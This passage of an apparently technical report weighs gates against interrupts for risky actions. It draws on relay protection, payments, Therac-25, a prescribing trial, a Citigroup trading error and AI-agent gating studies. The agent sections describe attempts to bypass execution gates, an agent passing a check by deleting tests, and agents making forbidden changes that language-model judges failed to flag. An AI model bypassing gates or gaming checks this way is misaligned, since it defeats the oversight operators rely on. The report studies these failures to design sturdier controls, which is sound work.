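DCUB does as well as the better of POTT and DCB on each kind of error, so neither scheme beats it on these errors, however serious each kind is. It does this by letting the relay distinguish a lost signal from a signal not to trip.

In normal operation each relay continuously sends a guard signal, which shows that the channel works and that the relay has detected no fault ahead. When it detects one, it replaces the guard signal with a trip signal. The relay at the other end can therefore receive three things:

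- While it receives the guard signal, it does not make a fast trip.
- If the guard signal changes to a trip signal, it trips, provided it has also detected a fault in Zone 2.
- If both signals disappear, it may trip for a Zone 2 fault during the next 150 milliseconds. After that it stops making fast trips, and the continued loss of signal raises an alarm.

DCUB executes by default for 150 milliseconds after the signal is lost, then blocks by default. This works because a fault detected just as the channel fails has probably caused the failure, which suggests that the fault is on the line. If the channel has been dead for an hour, the missing signal gives no information about a new fault. DCUB will overtrip if an external fault disables the channel, so its low error rate also depends on such failures being rare.

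The hybrid has drawbacks that the error counts don't include. Schweitzer and Kumm counted seven zones, timers and pieces of logic in a full DCUB scheme, compared with five for POTT and four for DCB. DCUB can also be slower than DCB. For ground faults on their example of a long line, the average clearing time was 14.7 cycles for POTT and DCUB but 7.4 for DCB. The difference comes from high-resistance faults, which only the relay at one end can detect at first. In DCB, that relay receives no blocking signal from the other end, so it trips. In POTT and DCUB, it waits for a permission signal, which the other relay can't send until it detects the fault.

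Silence can also have a third meaning here: the channel works and the relay at the other end has not blocked the trip, but it has not detected the fault either. Schweitzer and Kumm proposed a scheme that sends separate signals for blocking, permission and a direct order to trip, and also monitors the channel. While the channel works, the absence of a blocking signal is enough for a trip. When the channel fails, the relay gets a ten-cycle window like DCUB's. They calculated that this scheme would make as few errors as DCUB and clear faults in 4.7 cycles on average. These results are weaker evidence than a field trial because they come from a model, and because Schweitzer and Kumm worked for Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories and were presenting their own design. The reasoning behind the design is sound, though, and does not depend on the exact figures.

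Utilities can apply part of it to existing DCB schemes. NERC recommends setting modern relays to ignore short gaps, or "holes", in the blocking signal, and also finding and fixing their causes. WECC makes a similar suggestion for noisy channels and warns that any added delay must fit within the longest time a fault can safely last.

### What utilities have recorded

Field records show many more needless trips than failed or slow ones. WECC counted 104 errors in 2024 caused by wrong settings, logic or design. Of these, 70 were needless trips during a fault somewhere on the grid, and 25 were needless trips with no fault present. Only eight were failed or slow trips during a fault. WECC concludes that engineers generally choose dependability, the certainty of tripping when needed, over security, the certainty of not tripping otherwise. An earlier Oak Ridge National Laboratory study for the US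 Department of Energy also found that needless trips were by far the most common error in national data.

Communication failures show the same pattern. They caused 16 errors in the western grid in 2024, and all 16 were needless trips, 12 of them with no fault present. If most of the affected lines had used POTT, we would expect some slow trips. But WECC does not separate the cases by scheme, and the pattern could have another explanation.

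Utilities report errors by the "composite" protection system, which counts all the relays protecting a piece of equipment as one unit. In the 1oo2 arrangement from the previous section, if one relay fails to trip but the other trips in time, the equipment is protected and the utility has no error to report. If either relay trips needlessly, the breaker opens and the error counts. The records would therefore contain more needless trips than failures to trip even if individual relays made both errors equally often.

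Missing trips still occur. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) reports 53 protection errors in 1,223 operations on the western grid in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.3 percent. Six were failed or slow trips during a fault, more than in a typical quarter, and WECC planned to investigate.

The most direct field evidence on DCB comes from the Midwest Reliability Organization, which oversees part of the central North American grid. Wernette reports in *MRO Publishes Updated White Papers on Protection System Misoperations* that errors in DCB and overcurrent schemes often involve external faults. These errors are more likely to cause several outages at once than errors that occur without a fault. One would expect DCB to fail this way, and the failure happens when the grid has already lost, or is about to lose, the faulted line. Using an average cost for all overtrips may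 therefore underestimate the cost of those that DCB causes.

Better communication channels would reduce both kinds of error. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment*, which covers a region around the Great Lakes and the mid-Atlantic states, shows that protection errors fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024. It recommends replacing older communication schemes with optical fibre where feasible. However, ReliabilityFirst's 2026 presentations list communications among the causes it is monitoring after increases in 2025. Neither document gives separate error rates for POTT and DCB, so the model's ratio of 33 has not been tested against field data.

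### A rule for comparing expected losses

Comparing POTT and DCB required only the number of errors of each type and the harm each type causes. In most other systems, a designer has to estimate the number of errors first. For example, a company that pays its suppliers automatically may want to know whether to check payments before sending them or try to recall the bad ones afterward. The values below are invented.

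| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of proposed actions that are harmful | 0.001 |
| H | Harm from one such action if it goes through | to be found |
| c | Share of harmful actions that the interrupt stops in time | 0.6 |
| m | Share of harmful actions that the gate lets through | 0.1 |
| r | Share of good actions that the gate refuses | 0.02 |
| i | Share of good actions that the interrupt stops | 0.005 |
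| B | Loss from stopping one good action | $50 |
| D | Cost of the gate's delay, per good action | $1 |

Under default-execute, a proposed payment is harmful with probability p, and the interrupt misses it with probability 1 − c. The payment is good with probability 1 − p, and the interrupt wrongly stops it with probability i. The expected loss per payment is therefore:

pH(1 − c) + (1 − p)iB

Under default-block, the gate lets through a share m of the harmful payments, refuses a share r of the good ones and imposes the cost of delay on every good one. The expected loss is:

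pHm + (1 − p)(rB + D)

Default-block is better if the first loss exceeds the second. Putting the harm on one side and the cost to good actions on the other gives the rule:

**Block if pH(1 − c − m) > (1 − p)[(r − i)B + D].**

The left side is the extra harm the gate prevents compared with the interrupt, and the right side is the extra cost to good actions. With the example values, the left side is 0.0003 × H and the right side is about $1.75, so they are equal when H is about $5,800. If the loss from a bad payment is its amount, and the other values are the same for payments of all sizes, the company should check payments above that amount and let smaller ones go through.

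In whole numbers, ten of every 10,000 payments are harmful. The interrupt misses four of them and the gate misses one, so the gate prevents three more bad payments. The gate also stops about 150 more good payments than the interrupt does, which costs $7,500, and delays all 9,990 good payments, which costs $9,990. The total is about $17,500, or about $5,800 for each additional bad payment prevented.

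Small changes in the estimates can change this threshold a lot. Each row below changes one estimate and keeps the others at their original values.

| Change | Break-even H |
|---|---|
| None | $5,800 |
| One payment in 10,000 is harmful (p = 0.0001) | $58,300 |
| The interrupt never works in time (c = 0) | $1,900 |
| The interrupt stops 85% of harmful payments (c = 0.85) | $35,000 |
| The gate misses 30% of harmful payments (m = 0.3) | $17,500 |
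| The gate misses 40% of harmful payments (m = 0.4) | None |
| The gate refuses 10% of good payments (r = 0.1) | $19,100 |
| The gate causes no costly delay (D = 0) | $2,500 |

When m reaches 0.4, the gate misses four harmful payments in ten, the same as the interrupt. It then prevents no additional harm but still costs $1.75 for each good payment, so it is not worth using at any value of H. This matters most when the harm is very large, because people may assume that high stakes alone justify a gate. If approvers pass most requests without reading them, m can easily exceed 0.4, and the company would do better to improve the gate or rely on the interrupt.

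Delay accounts for more than half of the gate's cost in this example. Even a gate that misses very few bad payments can be a poor choice, because 999 of every 1,000 payments are good and all of them have to wait. A faster check may therefore be worth more than a more accurate one.

The same rule applies to the power-line comparison. The harmful actions are trips for external faults, and the good actions are trips for internal ones. POTT prevents 0.358 more overtrips a year than DCB but causes 11.87 more delayed trips, which are the wrongful blocks. D is close to zero because waiting for permission takes no longer than waiting for a blocking signal.

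Usually p is the hardest quantity to estimate, especially for a new system that has not yet caused any harm. The designer can instead calculate how common harmful actions would have to be to justify the gate. If a bad payment would cost $1 million and the other values stay the same, the gate is worthwhile when more than about one payment in 170,000 is harmful. The company may not know the true rate, but it can probably judge whether the rate is above or below that figure. This comparison also shows whether more research on p could change the decision.

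The rule uses averages and treats each action separately. Both simplifications can fail on a power grid. In Abboud's account of the Spanish blackout of 28 April 2025, relays disconnected generators because the voltage was too high. Those generators had been absorbing reactive power, which helps hold the voltage down, so each disconnection raised the voltage further and caused more disconnections. When actions interact like this, H depends on how many other systems are about to do the same thing, and a designer has to estimate the loss from the whole sequence.

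### The case against using probabilities

Some authors argue that this kind of calculation should not be used where the harm is permanent. Liu's *Establishing Structural Execution Boundaries for Irreversible AI Actions* (2026) proposes a World Reliability Ruleset to control the last step before an action. The ruleset applies after LERA, Liu's architecture for requiring a judgment, and determines whether an authorized action is also physically permissible.

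Under the ruleset, each constraint is either satisfied or violated, and a single violation blocks an action regardless of its expected benefit or who has approved it. Liu gives the example of a battery system that must not act when temperature differences between its cells exceed a safety limit, however much power the grid needs.

Liu argues that expected-value calculations assume losses can be traded against gains, but permanent losses can't be. Liu calls some outcomes "unacceptable not because they are likely, but because they are possible". In Liu's view, more accurate predictions don't help either, because they only let people see what is coming. Liu also argues that if safety is one term in a calculation, pressure for performance will gradually weaken it, and that more capable AI systems will become better at justifying whatever actions they select.

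Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, makes the narrower claim that a good score elsewhere must not make up for a failed requirement. Lavi's Right-to-Act protocol checks a proposed action against a list of required conditions and lets it proceed only if it meets every one. Reversibility is one possible condition, and others include authority, timing and sufficient evidence. Lavi does not say that probability can never justify an irreversible action.

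Lavi illustrates this with an online platform whose software proposes to disable a user's account. The account has been flagged repeatedly, resembles known malicious accounts and has a suspicious history, and the model's confidence is high. A system that adds up these signals would disable the account. But nobody has checked the context, and the signals could come from a hacked device or a coordinated campaign of false reports. Under Right-to-Act, the system doesn't disable the account without that check, and instead requests more information or refers the case to someone else.

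Lavi also offers a proof that scoring can't guarantee this result. A scoring system multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results and acts if the total reaches a threshold. In Lavi's example, one required condition fails but the other signals are strong enough to reach the threshold anyway. The proof works only if the threshold is low enough to allow this. With three conditions that each score 0 or 1, weights of 1 and a threshold of 3, the system acts only when all three are met, as Right-to-Act does. Lavi allows for this by saying that such a system has become a hard-constraint system. The proof is therefore a useful warning about where to set thresholds, but it doesn't show that scores and strict conditions are fundamentally different.

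### Small risks add up

Liu is right that a risk small enough to accept for one action can make permanent harm nearly certain over many actions. This is Liu's best argument. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing permanent harm, someone assessing a single action might reasonably accept that risk. But if the system carries out 10,000 such actions, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 percent. After 50,000 actions, it is over 99 percent.

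This is a good objection to setting a tolerance without counting the actions, but a weaker one to the expected-loss rule, which counts each action's share of the expected harm and so gives a total of one expected harm per 10,000 actions. A designer can also set a limit on the total risk and calculate the risk allowed per action. To keep the chance of any harm below 1 percent over 10,000 actions, the risk per action has to be below about one in a million.

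The expected-loss rule needs an adjustment when one loss could end the enterprise. It treats a single loss of $10 million as equal to 10,000 losses of $1,000, but a company might survive the small losses and be ruined by the large one. The designer can make this adjustment and still use probabilities, either by giving ruinous losses extra weight in H or by putting a separate limit on their total probability.

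### Gates miss too, and refusing can be permanent

A gate slows the accumulation of risk but does not stop it. If a gate misses one harmful action in ten, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per action falls to 1 in 100,000. Over 10,000 actions, the chance of at least one harm falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent, but over 100,000 actions it is back to 63 percent. An interrupt that stops 60 percent of harmful actions in time would leave a 33 percent chance of at least one harm over 10,000 actions. The gate is better on this measure, but the comparison again depends on how often each control fails.

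Liu's formal model leaves this out because it assumes that the system evaluates each constraint correctly. But a yes-or-no result can be wrong. At Warsaw, the gate on the spoilers wrongly indicated for nine seconds that the aircraft had not landed. Setting the limits also involves probability. Whoever sets the permitted temperature difference for a battery has to decide what probability of fire to accept at that limit, and Lavi's condition of "sufficient" evidence requires a similar decision about how much evidence is enough.

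The list of constraints is another weak point. Under the World Reliability Ruleset, an action proceeds if it violates no constraint, so the ruleset is effectively default-execute for unforeseen hazards, which nobody has written constraints for. The same is true of Right-to-Act, unless one of its conditions requires evidence that the situation is familiar. Neither proposal can therefore rule out every possible permanent harm, and a system that tried to would have to stop acting.

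More seriously, refusing to act can also cause permanent harm. The reactor in the previous section needed an injection of inhibitor, and a delayed trip on a power line can destroy a transformer. Liu lists "protective cutoffs" among the actions that need control, but a rule that wrongly blocks a battery's cutoff may cause the fire the cutoff was meant to prevent. If no probability can justify a permanent harm, the principle forbids both the action and the refusal, and gives the designer no way to choose between them.

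Liu partly accepts this. The ruleset does not guarantee that a system will remain available, and Liu describes a permanently blocked system as a choice to prioritize avoiding irreversible harm over continued operation. That choice is coherent for a system that is safe when stopped, but it doesn't work for a ventilator or a grid relay, where stopping the action is itself irreversible. Liu leaves emergency overrides to a separate technical specification, but any override needs a rule for when refusing does more harm than executing, which brings back the comparison the ruleset was meant to exclude.

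Lavi's example has a milder version of the same problem. If the suspicious account belongs to a fraudster, it stays open while someone gathers information, and the fraudster's victims may not get their money back. Lavi treats non-action as a valid outcome and doesn't account for the harm it can cause. A platform using the protocol would need to estimate that harm before deciding how long a review may take, or whether to restrict the account's payments during the review.

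Irreversibility affects two quantities in the expected-loss rule. A permanent harm usually has a larger H because nobody can repair it. If no one can stop an action once it starts, its c is close to zero, which lowers the break-even harm in the payment example from $5,800 to $1,900. For a catastrophic action in a system that can safely wait, the rule and Liu's principle will nearly always both lead to a gate, as long as the gate misses fewer harmful actions than the interrupt.

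Liu's concern about gradual erosion is also a good reason not to repeat the calculation for every action. An operator under pressure, or an AI system with a task to finish, may underestimate p each time. Designers can do the calculation in advance, use it to choose the conditions, and enforce them without exceptions. Power-line protection already works this way. Engineers compare the consequences of overtrips and delayed trips when they choose a scheme and its settings, and the relay then applies them within a few cycles without repeating the comparison.

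## If the default is block: building a gate that holds

The expected-loss rule treats m, the share of harmful actions that a gate lets through, as a known number. In practice, m depends on how well the gate is built. An action may reach the equipment by a route that has no gate, or the gate may check a value that has since changed. Either fault raises m even though nobody decided to accept more risk.

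Several examples below involve AI agents, programs in which a language model picks actions, such as cancelling a booking, and carries them out through software tools. Developers published several gates for agents in 2026, and some of the developers measured how well the gates worked.

### Every path to the action passes the gate

A gate controls only the routes that run through it. An agent may need permission to use a company's payment tool, but if it also holds the password to the company's bank account, it can pay without asking. The gate therefore belongs as close as possible to whatever performs the action, where all the routes meet.

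*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate of this kind. When an agent proposes an action, a separate program rewrites the proposal in a standard form, so that two differently arranged requests to send the same email become identical. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the rewritten text. The program applies the operator's policies to the action and the current state of the system, and decides to permit the action, deny it or defer it to a person. It signs a record containing the decision and the hash. The executor, which carries out actions, accepts an action only with a valid record whose hash matches, so the action does not run if the record is missing for any reason.

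Liu asked for a gate that only a valid judgment could open, but did not say how to build one. Faramesh is one way to build it, although most of its decisions would come from written policies and a person would make only the deferred ones.

Fatmi tried to get around the gate by calling a tool directly, going through a different software library, and reusing an old record for a new action. Each method failed in all 10,000 attempts. The gate also denied or deferred the action in all 200 trials in which the decision timed out or someone had thrown the kill switch. Half the decisions took less than 2.24 milliseconds, so the loss from delay, D in the expected-loss rule, is close to zero unless a person has to decide.

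These tests ran on one workstation, with an executor built to require the record. An ordinary payment service doesn't require it, so an operator would first have to take the service's password away from the agent. The reported "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation is also puzzling. Fatmi defines coverage as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid record, so taken literally, the figure means seven unauthorized executions in every 10,000 attempts. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced in the test, so the figure may include attempts that never executed. An operator should find out whether it does before relying on the claim that nothing can bypass the gate.

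### The condition can be measured

A gate needs a source of evidence that the party asking for the action can't alter. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested this on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline customers under a written policy. The airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the policy forbids it. In 78 percent of the failures by gpt-4o-mini, a small, older model, the final database was wrong even though no tool had reported an error.

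Reddy and colleagues put four gates in front of the agent's tools, each a short program that reads the booking database before the agent changes it. One allows a cancellation only if the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken make the booking eligible. The others check baggage changes, forbid changes to the number of passengers, and require the agent to read a record before altering it. With these gates, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent over 250 attempts, and a larger repeat with different random seeds gave almost the same gain. The newer gpt-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but they did not repeat that test.

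In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents without the gates handled it correctly at most once in 16 attempts, while agents with them succeeded all 16 times. The cancellation gate uses only the booking record, not the customer's story. Such a gate can enforce only rules that a program can check against the records. A rule that requires interpretation needs another kind of condition, such as human approval.

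A program that always gives the same answer can still be wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the benchmark's own correct solution and found large differences between gates.

| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

Of the baggage gate's 42 refusals, 40 were wrong. Someone who saw only the number of refusals might have thought the gate was preventing many errors. Almost all of the overall gain came from the cancellation gate. These results suggest that designers should measure r, the share of good actions refused, separately for each rule.

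Some checks have the opposite fault and pass because there is nothing to examine. If a gate accepts code whenever no test fails, an agent can pass it by deleting the tests. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found 47 gates with this kind of fault in their own catalogue, in code that had already passed review and shipped. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for law reports on a known list, so it never checked invented cases cited to a series not on the list.

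After repairing the gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested them on 209 pieces of deliberately damaged work, and the gates rejected every one. When they damaged the work in new ways without changing the gates, 23.3 percent of it got through. The earlier tests had guided the repairs, so they could no longer show how often the gates would miss damaged work. A designer who set m to zero in the expected-loss rule would have considerably overrated the gates.

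### The condition is still true when the action happens

The condition a gate checks can change before the permitted action runs. Faramesh therefore includes the policy version and a fingerprint of the system's state in each record, and makes records expire. The executor rejects a record if the policy or the state has changed by the time the record arrives.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), shows what can happen without that protection. It could treat patients with X-rays or electrons, and each needed its own beam settings and its own position of a turntable in the beam's path. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how AECL moved much of the responsibility for safety from hardware to software. The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and protective circuits that worked independently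 of its computer, but AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 excluded programming errors. It still gave a probability of four in a billion that the computer would select the wrong mode, without justifying the figure. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents.

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The software could mark data entry as complete before an operator had finished editing. It then spent about eight seconds setting the machine's magnets and did not detect a correction made during that time. Another part of the program read the corrected entry and used it to position the turntable. The beam settings therefore did not match the turntable position, and the software apparently did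 not compare them. The screen showed the settings as "verified" and the beam as ready.

The patient's prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, over about one square centimetre. He died five months later. On 11 April the same fault caused an overdose in a second patient at the clinic, who died three weeks later.

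The Therac-20 contained the same programming error. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using the machine, sometimes three times a week. He traced this to unusual ways of editing the treatment data. According to Leveson and Turner, the error was only a nuisance because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. The error injured no one on the machine with independent hardware, which is good evidence for keeping the gate outside the program it restrains.

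AECL later added a hardware circuit that detects a dangerous level of radiation and stops the beam after a single pulse. In this report's terms, the circuit is an automatic interrupt, and it protects against a wide range of faults, including ones nobody has found. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that designers of safety-critical systems still often replace hardware interlocks with software, and that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

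### A broken check has a chosen outcome

Every check fails sometimes, because a database is offline or the checking program crashes. If the designer has not decided what happens then, the outcome depends on how the code happens to handle the error. Faramesh is fail-closed, so it blocks the action when a check fails. Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail-open so that bugs in the gates would not cause new wrongful blocks. If one of these gates crashes, the system logs the error and lets the agent's request through.

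The payment example from the previous section can be used to compare failing open with failing closed. Suppose a check has broken and nobody can recall a payment once it has gone. Letting the payment through costs pH on average, where p is the share of payments that are harmful and H is the harm from one. Refusing it costs (1 − p)B on average, where B is the loss from stopping a good payment. With p at 0.001 and B at $50, the two costs are equal when H is about $50,000. The previous section found that a gate was justified for payments above about $5,800, so on these figures, payments between about $5,800 and $50,000 should have a gate that fails open.

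That conclusion holds only if checks crash at random. They may crash more often on strange requests, which may also be more dangerous. If one in a hundred payments whose check crashes is harmful, the break-even amount falls from $50,000 to about $5,000. If a fraudster can crash the check on purpose, nearly every payment that arrives that way will be harmful, and a fail-open gate offers no protection against that person. Fail-open gates therefore suit accidental faults and small losses better than deliberate attacks.

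The conclusion also depends on the company losing the whole $50 when a check breaks. Often the payment can wait a few minutes while the system retries the check. If the wait costs $2, failing closed becomes the better choice for any payment above about $2,000. But the system will retry only if it can distinguish a broken check from a refusal, and a plain "no" could be either.

### "Refused" and "could not check" are different answers

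"Refused" means that the gate checked the evidence and the condition did not hold. "Could not check" means that the gate could not determine whether the condition held. Both should normally block a dangerous action. After a refusal, somebody has to change or abandon the request, but after a failed check, somebody has to find the missing evidence or repair the gate, and the original request may be fine.

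Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, shows what happens when a gate combines them. The study used the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench and ran 2,160 conversations under four arrangements. With no gate, agents changed the database when policy required them to leave it alone in 60 of 540 conversations, or 11.1 percent. In the other three arrangements, a second language model checked each proposed change:

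- With verification alone, the system recorded a failed check and made the change anyway.
- With correction added, the system sent the objection back to the agent, which could try again twice. If the last version still failed, the system made the change anyway.
- With safe termination added, the system blocked a change that still failed, ended the conversation and handed it to a person.

Only the last of these is default-block. Recording an objection helps a later investigation, and asking for a correction may improve the request, but neither stops a determined or confused agent from acting.

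Im found no statistically significant reduction in forbidden changes even with blocking. In the retail tasks with the larger model, gpt-4.1, blocking turned 17 correct outcomes into failures and 4 failures into correct outcomes, although this difference could be due to chance after accounting for the number of comparisons.

Im traced two of the failures to missing evidence. The checking model received at most the last 20 messages, each cut to 800 characters, and only eight if the total was too long. In one case, a customer asked for a legitimate change to an order that was still pending. The word showing that the order was pending was at character 950 of a database reply, so the checker never received it. The checker rejected the request five times, mostly on the ground that the conversation did not confirm the order's status, and the system ended the conversation. In the other case, these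 limits removed the step in which the customer had proved their identity. The checker required proof that the agent already had, and the agent gave up.

In both cases the checker should have answered "could not check". A system that allowed that answer could then have sent it the full reply. Im did not measure how many other failures had the same cause, but the cut affected 59.4 percent of database replies in retail and only 27.5 percent in the airline tasks. The gates that Reddy and colleagues tested on the airline tasks avoided the problem by reading the database directly. That difference in the source of evidence is a likely reason for the better result, but the two studies don't prove it because they used different models and measured different things.

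When a checker can't read a file, the file may be bad work or the checker may be broken. Bhardwaj and colleagues decide between these based on who was allowed to write the file. An unreadable file counts as failed work if the agent was responsible for it, and as a failed check if it belongs to the checking system. The same rule covers missing files, so an agent can't escape a refusal by deleting what it was supposed to produce.

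*ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) extends the distinction to agents that control physical devices, where it also matters after an action. Its example is a robot that has to open a cabinet, put an object inside and close it. The table combines the paper's cases with the two answers above.

| What the system knows | Example | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| The condition does not hold. | The customer's fare does not allow cancellation. | Refuse and give the reason. |
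| The evidence is missing. | The order's status was cut from the message. | Hold the action and get the evidence. |
| The condition held earlier but no longer does. | The cabinet was open and has swung shut. | Open it again, then check again. |
| The action ran, but its result is unknown. | The robot released the object, but no sensor confirms where it is. | Look before repeating the action. |
| The action ran and failed. | A sensor shows that the cabinet did not open. | Retry, if the rules for that device allow it. |

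The unknown result is the most dangerous to get wrong. A system that treats silence as failure may repeat an action that has already succeeded, which is harmless when opening a cabinet but not when giving a dose of medicine. Li and colleagues tested their rules only in simulation. In case studies with autonomous agents, their system made every necessary repair, such as reopening the cabinet, and never improperly repeated an action while evidence was missing.

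### A refusal leaves the process somewhere safe

A correct refusal can still leave a customer unserved or a patient untreated. In one of the airline tasks Reddy and colleagues ran, the gate blocked a forbidden change, the agent kept running into the same refusal, and all five attempts failed. Limiting retries and then handing over to a person, as in the strongest arrangement Im tested, at least ends the loop, but the handover helps only if someone is there to take over.

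Medicine has a well-measured example of a gate that was too strong. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can increase its effect enough to cause dangerous bleeding. Hospital ordering systems can warn a doctor who prescribes both, but clinicians ignore many warnings (AHRQ PSNet, *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, 2016). Brian Strom and colleagues therefore tried something close to a hard block, which clinicians could get past only by taking extra steps, usually a call to the pharmacy.

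Strom and colleagues' randomized trial, published in 2010, assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to either this block or the usual practice, in which a pharmacist called the clinician about the combination. They counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts with the block (57.2 percent) and 20 of 148 with the usual practice (13.5 percent).

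The block had worked, but the university's review board stopped the trial after six months. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, four patients in the group with the block went without one of the drugs when they needed it, though none came to harm. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) report in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* that the block had either delayed the antibiotic, which is unsafe for a patient with an infection, or led someone to stop the warfarin by mistake.

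The expected-loss rule gives a rough idea of the trade-off. At the success rate of usual practice, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have led clinicians to drop the order, so the block prevented about 85 more orders, but it also delayed four treatments. If all 85 orders were mistakes, the block did more good than harm unless a delay was more than about 21 times as harmful as a risky combination. But some of the 85 may have been right for the patient, and the comparison counts orders, not cases of bleeding. Four cases are also too few to estimate how often a delay would kill a patient.

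Other research is inconclusive. Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of computerized prescribing alerts, 58 of which found that prescribing improved. But most of the studies failed the review's quality criteria, and few measured what happened to patients.

The delays in Philadelphia suggest that a strong gate needs a clear way for the person it blocks to request an urgent exception, someone available to grant it, and a time limit on the request. The gate should also refuse only the action in question, because a clinician who stops a patient's warfarin to satisfy the system removes the original danger but creates a new one.

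### Overrides are limited and recorded

An exception needs limits too, because a gate that anyone can dismiss depends on the attention of whoever dismisses it. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business encountered both hard and soft blocks within a minute. The account below comes from the 2024 *Final Notices* of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the British regulators that fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million.

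The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares across 349 stocks. The trader checked one figure on the screen, which should have shown the total value. The price feed for that figure was down and the software substituted a price of minus one, so the screen showed minus 58 million, which looked about right.

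A window then listed 711 warnings, 65 of them hard blocks and the rest soft. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings at once, and overrode them without reading the whole list.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader creates the basket. | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancel some orders. | 58 | $248 billion |
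| The trader confirms the rest. | 291 | $196 billion |
| The trading system rejects a few more. | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system starts selling the rest. | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend orders during selling. | 242 | $163 billion |

The trading algorithm was set to spread the sales over the day, which left time to stop them. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order after about 14 minutes, but the firm had already sold $1.4 billion of shares. A major European share index fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales, and the firm lost $48 million.

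The hard blocks worked on the conditions they checked, stopping any single stock order worth more than $2 billion or larger than 200 million shares. The remaining 291 orders averaged about $670 million each, so each could pass even though together they were worth about $195 billion. The New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion at the time of the accident. The London desk had only a soft block on the total, at $100 million. The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total would have prevented the incident.

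The soft block on the total also failed to show the most important information, the value of the whole basket, which the firm calls "Wave notional." Because the price feed was down, the message read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." The software put this message at the bottom of a list of 711 warnings and let the trader dismiss it with the others. Since the gate could not check the order's size, the system should have held the order until a price was available.

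The gate was also weaker on one route. A hard block stopped orders sent directly to an exchange if they exceeded 95 percent of a stock's average daily trading volume. Orders sent through the firm's trading algorithms faced only a soft block, at 30 percent of that volume. According to the FCA, the hard block would have cancelled every order in the basket if it had covered both routes.

Within two weeks the firm had added a $4 billion hard block on the total value of a basket, extended the 95 percent limit to the second route and cut the limit for a single stock order from $2 billion to $250 million. Soft blocks still cover smaller departures, where a trader often has a good reason to continue. This division is sensible if the trader has to deal with each serious warning separately and the firm records who overrode it and why.

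Changing a limit is also a way to override a gate, so a block is soft if the people it restrains can edit the limit, even if the firm's policy calls it hard. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders on another of the firm's desks made about 985 changes to a hard limit on the size of price quotes, 31 of them increases, without the approval that the firm's policy required. The PRA found that the traders did not know they needed approval.

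### How a failing gate shows itself

Frequent overrides are usually the earliest sign that a gate is failing. They may mean that the rule is wrong, that people have stopped reading the warnings, or both. In 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that managers of a regional share-trading business did not monitor overrides of soft blocks. That November, a trader on the desk later responsible for the $444 billion order dismissed a warning about a real fault, explaining that the same window often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. A firm can find such rules by counting the overrides of each one and checking how many were justified. It can then correct the rule or make its warning harder to dismiss.

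Operators of the Therac-25 learned the same lesson. The machine often stopped or delayed treatment, and before the accidents this had caused only inconvenience. When it stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" during the first overdose in Tyler, the operator pressed the "P" key to proceed, as she normally did, which allowed the machine to fire again. The instructions explained the message only as a "dose input 2" error, and the display wrongly showed an underdose, so she had no way to tell this stop from the harmless ones.

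Workarounds are harder to count because they leave no record of a refusal. The limit changes at Citigroup were one example. In hospitals, a clinician may stop one drug to get another past the system. A sudden change in how people phrase, split or route their requests is worth investigating, particularly if many requests now fall just below a limit.

Refusals and alerts may also go to people who do not act on them. The system produced 284 alerts about oversized orders as the $444 billion order began to execute, but the desk covering for absent colleagues did not pass them on. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 notices that orders had been suspended. That team emailed the first desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

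Reading an AI agent's conversations may not reveal the problem. Im had two people label 120 conversations, and they confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. A language model asked to judge the conversations passed all 11, and a much stronger model still passed six. A simple program caught all 11 by checking whether the database had changed against whether the task called for a change. Somebody must specify in advance which tasks call for a change, and the program can't determine whether a permitted change was the right one, but it doesn't rely on judging the conversation.

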